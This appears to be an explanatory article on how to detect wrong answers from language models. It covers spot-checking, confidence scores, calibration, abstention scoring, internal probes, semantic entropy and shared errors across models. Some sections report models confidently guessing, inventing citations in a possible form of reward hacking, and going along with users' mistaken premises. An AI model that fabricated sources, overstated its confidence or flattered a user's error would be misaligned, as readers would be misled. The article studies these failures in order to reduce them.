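
chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − share of claims that are wrong)^(number of claims checked)

If 10% of the claims are wrong, five checks find an error with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. It takes 22 checks to reach 90%. The fewer the errors, the more checks it takes:

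| Share of claims that are wrong | Chance that five checks find an error | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 11 |
| 10% | 41% | 22 |
| 5% | 23% | 45 |
| 2% | 10% | 114 |

Finding no errors in five checked claims is weak evidence that a text is accurate. Even if 45% of its claims were wrong, there would be a 5% chance of finding no errors in five. Finding one error is much more informative, and a good reason to check the rest.

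The formula assumes a long text. If a text has 30 claims and three are wrong, checking five claims finds at least one error 43% of the time. Checking 16 is enough for a 90% chance, but that is still more than half of the claims.

Errors also cluster in some texts. In Xu and colleagues' audit, 42% of all the overviews had no unsupported claims. If unsupported claims had been spread evenly, only about 22% of overviews with 13 claims would have had none. A reader who checks several claims in one good answer therefore learns little about the system's next answer. Checking one claim in each of 22 answers is a better way to judge a system than checking 22 claims in a single answer.

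A reader looking for errors in a single text will probably find more by checking claims that contain exact percentages, dates or names than by checking claims at random. In the audit of video citations, the unsupported claims often included one that wasn't in the video. These details make a sentence sound more authoritative, and they are also the quickest to search for. The error rate among claims chosen this way will probably be higher than in the text as a whole.

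## What a model's own confidence reveals

Checking claims against sources requires a source for every claim. If a model is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, low confidence would be an easier way to spot possible errors.

A chatbot's "confidence" can mean three different things. Tone is the confidence in its wording, such as "definitely" or "I think", and it sways readers whether or not it is justified. Stated confidence is a number, such as 90%, that the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. Word probabilities are the figures the model computes for every word that could come next, and most readers never see them. The three can conflict, as when a model writes "definitely" before a date that was barely more probable than the next candidate, then states 95% confidence in that date.

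### Word probabilities

The usual way to turn the probabilities of an answer's tokens (words or pieces of words) into a single score is the average log-probability:

average log-probability = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token it wrote, and n is the number of tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average log probability is −0.34, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.71 per token. Many papers report perplexity, which carries the same information but rises as the wording becomes less probable.

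The main weakness of this score is that one fact can be worded in many ways. In an example from Pesaranghader and Li, a model fills the gap in "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates" with "raise" at 60%, "cut" at 30% and "hold" at 10%. Suppose the model instead split the 60% evenly between "raise" and "increase". The forecast would be the same, but no word would have more than 30%. Entropy, another common measure of uncertainty, is the sum of −p log p over the possible words. It would rise from 0.90 to 1.31. Both changes look like greater doubt about interest rates, but the model is only less certain about which synonym comes next.

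Averaging token probabilities can also hide a model's uncertainty about one detail. If a ten-token sentence has nine tokens at 0.99 and a year at 0.2, the geometric mean is still 0.84. Using the lowest token probability avoids this. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) used that number alone to predict which maths problems a small model could solve. This method scored 0.76, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 for the paper's own specially trained model.

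Perplexity does worse on factual questions. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (Yao, Feng and Xia, 2026) tested it on four question sets with four open models. For Llama 2 7B and two Qwen3 models, its AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.62, not much better than guessing. For Gemma 2 2B it was between 0.59 and 0.76.

### Asking the model whether it is right

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues showed a model a question with the model's own proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true, and measured the probability of the token "True". This measure, P(True), largely avoids the problem of synonyms, because the reply is a single word however the answer was phrased. They also trained a model to estimate P(IK), for "I know", the chance that it can answer a question at all, which a system can use before it writes anything.

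Yao and colleagues tested a version of P(True) that uses the probability of "false". Its AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.81, and it beat perplexity in 14 of 16 comparisons. Both exceptions involved Gemma.

Few chatbot users can see token probabilities, but anyone can ask the model for a percentage, which it generates as text like the rest of its answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they do. Evidence from small models gives this some support. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether right or wrong, so the percentage is little help in judging whether an answer is accurate.

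### Calibration error, and why a low one can be useless

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group × |average confidence − share correct|)

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are correct, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 55 are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05. Each group contains half of the answers, so the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125.

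Of the 200 answers, 125 (62.5%) are correct. Stating 62.5% confidence every time would reduce the calibration error to zero but give an AUROC of only 0.5, as the constant 90% did in the worked test on 1,000 answers. The model that varied its confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.58, despite its larger calibration error.

A model can also be badly calibrated and still separate correct answers from wrong ones. If it stated 99% for each of the 125 correct answers and 95% for each of the 75 wrong ones, its calibration error would be 0.36, which is very poor. But its AUROC would be 1, and a user who noticed the pattern could reject everything below 97%. Bad calibration can often be repaired by testing the stated confidences on a batch of answers and rescaling them, but rescaling can't make them informative if the model states the same confidence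 for every answer.

Pesaranghader and Li recommend using calibration error to detect models that are confidently wrong, because entropy misses errors that a model makes with high probability every time. Calibration error can show that such errors are common in a batch, but not which answers contain them.

The result also depends on how researchers draw the groups. The Brier score, which needs no groups, is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the score improves with both better calibration and better sorting.

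### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

Early evidence suggested that training on human approval damages calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the probability the model gave to an option closely matched how often options with that probability were right, but the match was much worse after reinforcement learning. The perplexity results may show the same effect, because of the four models Yao and colleagues tested, only Gemma appears to have had no chat training.

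Those findings concern the model's internal probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites work from 2023 in which the confidence percentages stated by approval-trained models could be better calibrated than their token probabilities, although still too high. Asking a model how confident it is therefore became more attractive as its internal probabilities became less well calibrated.

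*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models and found large differences in their stated confidence. The researchers wrote 200 four-option multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could train on them. Some need careful calculation, some ask for the exact word at a given place in a famous book, and 50 are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A good forecaster should state about 25% confidence on those 50.

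Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. Nearly all of its stated probabilities were close to 25% or above 80%. GPT-5 scored 0.141 when set to reason briefly and 0.117 at its standard setting, so more reasoning seems to help.

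A person with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, almost level with the best models, despite being right less often (70.5%, against 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro). Had Gemini stated 82.7% confidence every time, its score would have been 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143, so varying its confidence cut the score by 28%. The same calculation for the person gives 0.208, so varying confidence cut that score by about half, which makes the person's confidence look more informative. With one volunteer this is only suggestive, but it shows how higher accuracy can improve a model's Brier score without making its confidence more informative.

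Good results in English may not carry over to other languages. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on exam questions in English and several African languages. In the African languages, stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.561, compared with 0.429 for token probability. An error of 0.561 means that a stated percentage was off by 56 points on average, which makes it nearly worthless to people using those languages. In English, the two measures were about equally well calibrated. Token probability was better at ranking answers in both English and the African languages.

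### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A model can also show doubt by declining to answer, which researchers call abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue that models abstain too rarely because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than a model gets for admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit for admitting ignorance, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

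Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and charge a matching penalty for errors:

penalty for a wrong answer = t / (1 − t)

If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns an average of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. When the threshold t is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer that is 90% likely to be right is then worth an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points. One that is 60% likely to be right is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model would score better by abstaining.

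In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on four models with 4,326 short factual questions. The first four columns of numbers are from ordinary questions, with wrong and missing answers worked out from the published scores. The last column is from questions that stated a rule equivalent to losing one point per error.

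| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong | Right minus wrong, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 7 | 14 |

On accuracy alone, Claude Opus 4.5 comes last by a wide margin. When wrong answers are penalized, it moves ahead of GPT-5 and Grok 4 because it left a third of the questions unanswered. Telling the models the scoring rule improved every model's score, so they could adjust to it somewhat. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores and would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

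Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard: the model abstained unless two of its answers agreed. This cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% and its right answers from 49% to 42%. A company that compared the two versions only by accuracy would choose the one without the safeguard, even though it gives about three times as many wrong answers.

Models released since then make fewer errors when tests penalize them. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models, introduced a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, whose score is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. At its launch in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero. The scores and accuracy figures that Artificial Analysis and a later ranking give for three models from 2026 allow an estimate of their wrong answers:

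| Model | Right | Wrong | Score | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 20 | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 66% or less | 12% or less | 54 | 15% or less |

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model in its ranking but only third by score. Gemini 4 Carbon comes first in the later ranking, even though Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly. The last column matters most to a reader who takes each answer at face value, and the difference between 39% and 15% is large. The questions are deliberately hard, so everyday error rates should be lower.

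A model that can answer few questions correctly can also have a low rate of wrong answers if it declines the rest. In another ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines, so a model that declined every question would score 0%.

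Newer versions of a model don't always abstain more often. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic writes that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without outside sources. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. A user may prefer the newer model if they can check its answers, and the older one otherwise.

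### Objections to the incentive argument

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that better grading can't solve the problem. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, always has to produce a next token. Its probabilities reflect how common a pattern was in the training text. In their view, nothing in the model represents whether a statement is true, and training it to write "I don't know" only adds another pattern. They favour an external program that checks each claim against a database of facts and blocks the ones that fail.

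They are right that "I don't know" is a learned pattern, but the pattern is useful to readers if it appears mostly where the answer would have been wrong. Experiments can test whether it does. The models in the *Nature* study abstained more as the stated threshold rose and scored better when given the rule, which would be hard to explain if they had no usable signal of their own errors. But their heavy overconfidence at high penalties suggests that the signal is weak or that they use it badly. The external program works only where someone has already collected the facts, and a birthday missing from the training text may well be missing from the database too.

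Another doubt is whether rewards in training cause the guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested this with 900 questions on law, science and medicine, using twelve open models at different stages of training. Training after the pretraining stage raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations made the problem much worse in the fully trained models, but not in the three models that had only been pretrained.

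This could be because raters rewarded answers that look well sourced, or simply because later training taught the models to follow instructions, including an instruction to supply references they don't have. Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be greatest where inventing was most tempting, but it wasn't. The paper concludes "possibly, but not proven", because proof would require changing the reward during training and observing the effect.

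*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment of that kind, though on abstention rather than citations. The researchers rewarded models during training for saying "I don't know" and varied the size of the reward. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The reward evidently can change how often a model guesses, which supports the central point of Kalai and colleagues. The experiment doesn't show how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from the way they are graded.

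Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. A model that abstains well when a test states the penalty for wrong answers might still guess when someone asks a plain question. They add that search alone does not stop guessing, because ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

### Training a model to report its confidence

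Developers can also reward the confidence estimate itself. The Brier score, where lower is better, suits this because a model gets its best expected score when its confidence estimate matches its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, an estimate of 60% gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, while an estimate of 95% gives 0.36.

A model can learn to state confidence that matches its accuracy only by trying different numbers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning works with the confidence values the model already produces. If the model almost always writes 95%, it rarely tries 60%, even when 60% would earn a better reward. The paper's solution is to train the model on examples with a wider range of confidence values before starting reinforcement learning.

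Yang and colleagues trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. One version of Qwen3 4B, which learned from a stronger model's explanations, chose to solve 82.4% of the maths problems and was able to solve 81.8%. Its overall estimate was close, but it made the right decision on only 79.0% of the problems, fewer than if it had chosen to solve them all. A version trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each right decision, got 87.8% right.

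The training can also damage the ability the model is being trained to assess. When Yang and colleagues trained models to give only the decision, the models kept on average about a third of their maths ability, but they kept all of it when trained with reinforcement learning.

### Probes that read a model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal state to estimate whether an answer is wrong. Each layer of the model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers. To build a probe, researchers have the model answer many questions with known answers, save some of these numbers, and label each answer right or wrong. They then train the probe to recognize which patterns in the numbers go with errors. The trained probe can score a new answer from a single run of the model, and the one Yao and colleagues built uses less than 2% as much computation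 as generating the answer.

A model's internal activity may be a better guide to its accuracy than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models hold well-calibrated information about their accuracy along one direction in their internal activity. Their stated confidence lies along a nearly unrelated direction, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same direction. When the researchers read the accuracy signal and adjusted the stated confidence to match it, calibration error fell substantially.

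Probes are less reliable on topics outside their training because they can learn signs of a topic along with signs of error. Yao and colleagues tried to remove the topic by subtracting the part of the answer's representation that points in the same direction as the question's. If each representation were only two numbers, say (1, 0) for the question and (3, 2) for the answer, this would leave (0, 2). They trained one probe on the remainder and another on the remainder together with the question's representation.

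The table gives AUROC for Qwen3 14B. SAPLMA is an older probe that uses only the answer. For the last column, the probes were trained on general questions and tested on biomedical ones they had not been trained on. Perplexity and asking the model need no such training, so their figures stay the same.

| Signal | General trivia | Biomedical questions | Biomedical, new to the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
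| Perplexity | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Asking whether the answer is false | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| SAPLMA | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| New probe, question removed | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| New probe, with question | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

On familiar topics, the probes usually beat the simpler signals. On the new topic, SAPLMA did little better than guessing, while the probe with the question removed did almost as well as before. Yao and colleagues stress that it transferred better than any other probe they tested. But asking the model to judge its own answers did slightly better, at 0.79, and the same was true for the larger Qwen3 model. For Llama 2 and Gemma, which are older and smaller, the probe did better than asking. Someone who has no marked answers on a topic may therefore gain little from a probe if the model is good at judging its own answers.

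Using a probe also requires access to the model's internal activity. Developers and people who run open models on their own machines have that access, but users of commercial chatbots don't. A company could run a probe on its own service and show users the result next to each answer. Otherwise, users can judge the model's confidence only by the percentage it states and whether it declines to answer.

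## Agreement among repeated answers

Anyone can ask a chatbot the same question more than once and compare the answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates. Each date looked plausible alone, but someone who saw all three would have known that at least two were wrong.

The answers vary because a chatbot usually picks each word partly at random, favoring more probable ones. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences, "Lionel Messi is a" and "John Smith is a". A model trained on a lot of text about Messi will write "footballer" nearly every time. For John Smith, many occupations are about equally probable, so each attempt may produce a new one. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At a temperature of zero, the model picks the most probable word each time,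 so asking again reveals little.

### Checking each sentence against other attempts

SelfCheckGPT compares a text with other versions written by the same model. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then 20 more versions of each. In the most accurate variant of the method, a language model checks whether each new version supports a given sentence from the original passage. The sentence's score is the share of versions that don't support it, so a sentence that 15 of the 20 versions don't support scores 0.75.

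The variant that needs the least computation only counts words. It finds which word in the sentence appears least often across all the versions, on the assumption that a year or place name that appears only once is probably invented.

People judged all 1,908 sentences in the original passages and found errors in 73% of them. Manakul and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, averaged over all cutoffs. Flagging sentences at random would score 73%. The best variant scored 93%, the word count 86%, and GPT-3's own word probabilities at most 88%.

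Comparing the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the 20 versions barely improved this result. But it raised the score from 53% to 65% on a harder task, finding completely invented sentences in passages that were not entirely invented. Repeated answers can therefore partly replace a source, but a real source is better. GPT-3 also made far more errors than current models do, and errors are easier to find when they are that common.

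### Grouping answers by meaning

Two answers can agree without sharing any wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a measure that ignores such differences. Their method samples ten answers to a question and puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together as answers to a question about the capital of France. The method then measures how evenly the answers spread over the groups:

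semantic entropy = −sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × ln of that share)

If seven of ten answers give one birthday, two give another and one gives a third, the semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If all ten give the same date, the entropy is 0.

| How the ten answers divide | Semantic entropy, in nats |
|---|---|
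| All the same | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.80 |
| All different | 2.30 |

Ten answers split 5–5 have lower entropy than ten split 7–2–1, even though the most common answer has less support. A reader who cares mainly about the most common answer might prefer to use its share instead of entropy.

This version needs only the text of the answers. Another version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, and the two performed about equally well.

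Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology and simple maths. Its AUROC for detecting wrong answers averaged 0.79 across the 30 combinations of model and question set, about as good as Check A in the worked test on 1,000 answers. Three other methods scored 0.69 or 0.70: entropy that ignored meaning, asking the model whether its answer was true, and a probe. Unlike the probe, semantic entropy needed no marked answers for training.

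Some false alarms come from how the method groups answers. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in different groups and flagged a correct answer. Correct answers can also differ. The number of jurors in a criminal trial depends on the country, so a model that answers 12 one time and 15 the next may be right both times.

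### Long texts and the cost of extra answers

When a model writes a long text a second time, it may cover different facts, such as someone's family instead of their career, so Farquhar and colleagues check long texts claim by claim. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims, 45 of which were wrong. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim might answer, then answered each question three times. They counted the claim itself as a fourth answer to each question and scored the claim by its average semantic entropy over the six questions.

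That takes 18 extra answers per claim, or about 130 for an average biography of seven claims. A single short question takes ten answers, plus the entailment tests. The software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, in both directions, so it runs 18 tests if all ten answers agree and 90 if they all differ. Yarin Gal, the study's senior author, told the University of Oxford that this is "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. The extra computation seems reasonable for a question about a drug dose, but less so for every sentence of a school essay.

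Fewer than 20 versions may be enough. SelfCheckGPT's scores for whole passages had a correlation of 0.78 with human judgements when it used 20 versions, and 0.76 when it used four.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Han, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presents a substitute that needs only one answer. A developer first runs the full method on a batch of questions, then trains a probe to predict from the model's internal activity whether the semantic entropy would be high. Nobody has to mark answers as right or wrong. For a company that runs the model, this greatly reduces the computation needed for checking. However, the probe also learns to miss any error that semantic entropy misses.

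### Errors that the model repeats every time

If all ten answers contain the same error, their semantic entropy is 0, just as it is for a fact the model has learned well. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect only arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right mutation and sometimes a similar wrong one. But a model that has learned a common misconception from its training text may repeat it every time. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024).

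In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the first. They found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, depending on the model and questions, and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the check tends to rank these errors as safer than correct answers. A repeated error scores 0, so it can tie with a correct answer but can't rank as riskier. If 80% of correct answers also score 0 and the rest score slightly higher, the AUROC is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Probes trained on marked answers did better, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86, but they too were worse at detecting repeated errors than varying ones.

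Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Suppose a small model gives 40 varying and 10 self-consistent errors per 100 answers, and a larger one gives 10 of each. If semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.9 on varying errors and 0.45 on self-consistent ones, its overall AUROC falls from 0.81 for the small model to 0.68 for the larger one. In this example, the larger model is much more accurate, but semantic entropy is worse at detecting its errors.

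Most results since 2024 have been lower than those in the founding study. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.48 to 0.62 on GPT-5.4 across seven sets of tasks.

Training can make repeated errors less common. Li and colleagues trained models on several wordings of each correct answer. Afterwards, the models varied their wording on all questions, but the meaning of their answers varied mainly when they were wrong. For Qwen2.5 7B on trivia questions, this training and a second round raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.84.

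### How many errors are of this kind

Estimates differ widely, partly because researchers count repeated errors differently. In the largest study of agreement, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people drew 265,000 answers from three versions of GPT-4.1. On hard science questions, 77% of the full model's results had high agreement, meaning at least 80%. The most common answer was wrong in 48% of those results and in 52% of all results, so about 71% of these errors came with high agreement.

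The GPT-5 figure in the table comes from Kalai and colleagues' test of a safeguard in which the model abstained unless two of its answers agreed.

| Study | Task | What counts as repeated | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, questions about Wikipedia passages | Ten identical answers | 12% |
| Kalai and colleagues | GPT-5, short factual questions | Two answers agree | 32% |
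| Ding | GPT-4.1, four-option science questions | At least 40 of 50 answers agree | 71% |
| Pawar and colleagues | Seven sets of tasks | All answers in one group | 39% to 99% |

The safeguard removed 68% of GPT-5's wrong answers and 14% of its right ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.77. So asking twice still worked well on short factual questions with a fairly recent model. Ding's questions are harder for this check because they require reasoning and offer only three wrong options. Agreement was a better guide to accuracy on maths problems with answers from 0 to 999, for all three versions of GPT-4.1.

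The figures from Pawar and colleagues may be too high. They grouped answers by a numerical measure of similarity instead of entailment, so answers that differ only in a year or a digit can end up in the same group. The 99% comes from summaries of financial texts, which they compared whole rather than claim by claim. When they used a measure that keeps small differences in similarity, the AUROC for GPT-5.4's summaries rose from 0.49 to 0.75, so the summaries evidently did vary. It didn't help with GPT-4.1-mini.

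Pawar and colleagues also looked for signs of doubt in the word probabilities of the same samples. In six of the seven sets of tasks, even when all the answers to a question fell into one group, the model typically gave its words lower probabilities if the answers were wrong. But 21% to 56% of these repeated errors, depending on the set, looked more confident than the median correct answer. That figure would be about 50% if the word probabilities carried no information, so they helped a good deal on some tasks and not at all on others. Multiplying the lowest figures together and then the highest gives a range of 8% to 55% for the share of all errors that would look safe by both signs.

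### Asking a second model

A second model may not make the same mistake as the first. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5 14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen repeated one error every time. Comparing the two models' answers would have exposed many of the other errors.

Other studies find much more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models overlapped more, even when they came from different companies. In a study by Manrique and colleagues on Colombian law questions, models that answered incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3%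 right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

These results are compatible, because the 60% and 87% exclude every question that at least one model got right, and those are the questions where a second model helps. The kind of question also matters, because two models can easily choose the same tempting wrong option or repeat the same popular myth, but are unlikely to make up the same birthday. This may be why nearly all the references that at least three of Naser's models named were real.

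Different chatbots make strongly similar errors in forecasts, even without fixed options to choose from. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, so a second chatbot's forecast adds much less information than a second person's.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how accuracy and correlation combine. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims they see, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

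share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8%. Replacing the second model with a less similar one that lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%. Replacing it instead with one that accepts only 10% of false claims, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.3%.

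Gorbett and colleagues found much the same with 15 open models, using probes to read each model's verdict. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but both models accepted the same false claim nearly as often (8.9% against 9.8%). With another type of probe, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. When choosing a second model, accuracy therefore matters more than who made it.

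### Asking again in a new conversation

A chatbot user can do a simple version of this check by asking the same question in two or three new conversations, with any memory feature switched off. If a model gives a certain wrong date 30% of the time, and that was its first answer, the chance that two new conversations both repeat it is 0.3², or 9%. An answer that the model gives 95% of the time has a 90% chance of being repeated in both, whether it is correct or a misconception.

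The question should ask for a specific detail, since two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question will often agree by chance. With multiple-choice questions, changing the order of the options helps, because Ding found that some of the agreement came from an option's position in the list.

Asking a model about the opposite claim can expose some repeated errors. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and the user can notice this without knowing which is true. The check misses the error if the model accepts only the false claim, because the model then doesn't contradict itself.

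Asking "are you sure?" in the same conversation is a different test, because the model's first answer is now part of the text it is continuing and the second answer isn't independent. The question also hints that the first answer may be wrong, and Cherif notes that training on human approval can make models agree with a user's mistaken premise. The model may therefore keep a wrong answer or change a right one.

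Farquhar and colleagues tried something close to those words, though none of the experiments used them exactly. They showed GPT-4 each claim from biographies it had written, along with the text before it, and asked whether the claim was likely to be true. This was much worse at finding the wrong claims than asking new questions and comparing the answers. Which method works better may depend on the model, since Cherif found self-evaluation slightly better than comparing five answers (0.69 against 0.64) on models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

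## How the automatic checks compare and combine

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 in Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 study, and between 0.48 and 0.62 in a later one with GPT-5.4. The two studies used different models, questions and ways of marking the answers, so the drop alone doesn't show that the method works worse on newer models. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, sort tests of hallucination detection by where the answers come from, which failures count as errors, and whether the marks apply to words, sentences or whole answers. They caution against comparing scores from tests that differ in these ways. Running every check on the same answers gives a fairer comparison.

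### Many checks on the same answers

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 methods on four open models from the Llama and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The 17 question sets include trivia, summaries, maths, code and requests that need a software tool. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with reference answers and marked it right or wrong. The table shows six of the methods, with AUROC averaged over all question sets and models. The times are for Llama 3.2 3B on a single data-centre processor.

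| Check | Access needed | Extra time per answer | AUROC | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text only | 0.1 s | 0.61 | Models that always state high confidence |
| Asking whether the answer is right | Text and word probabilities | 1.7 s | 0.70 | Misconceptions the model also accepts when asked |
| Perplexity | Word probabilities | Under 0.1 s | 0.68 | Errors in highly probable wording |
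| Agreement with five more answers (SelfCheckGPT) | Text only | 4.4 s | 0.66 | Errors the model repeats |
| Semantic entropy | Text and word probabilities | 4.4 s | 0.60 | Errors the model repeats |
| Trained probe (SAPLMA) | Internal activity, marked answers | Under 0.1 s | 0.75 | Topics outside its training |

None of these checks uses a source. The small entailment checkers that scored about 78% on LLM-AggreFact compared each claim with a document, so their scores don't belong in this table.

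Agreement takes about 100 times as long as perplexity because the model has to write five more answers, yet it was slightly worse at ranking. The probe is as fast as perplexity, but somebody first has to mark enough answers to train it.

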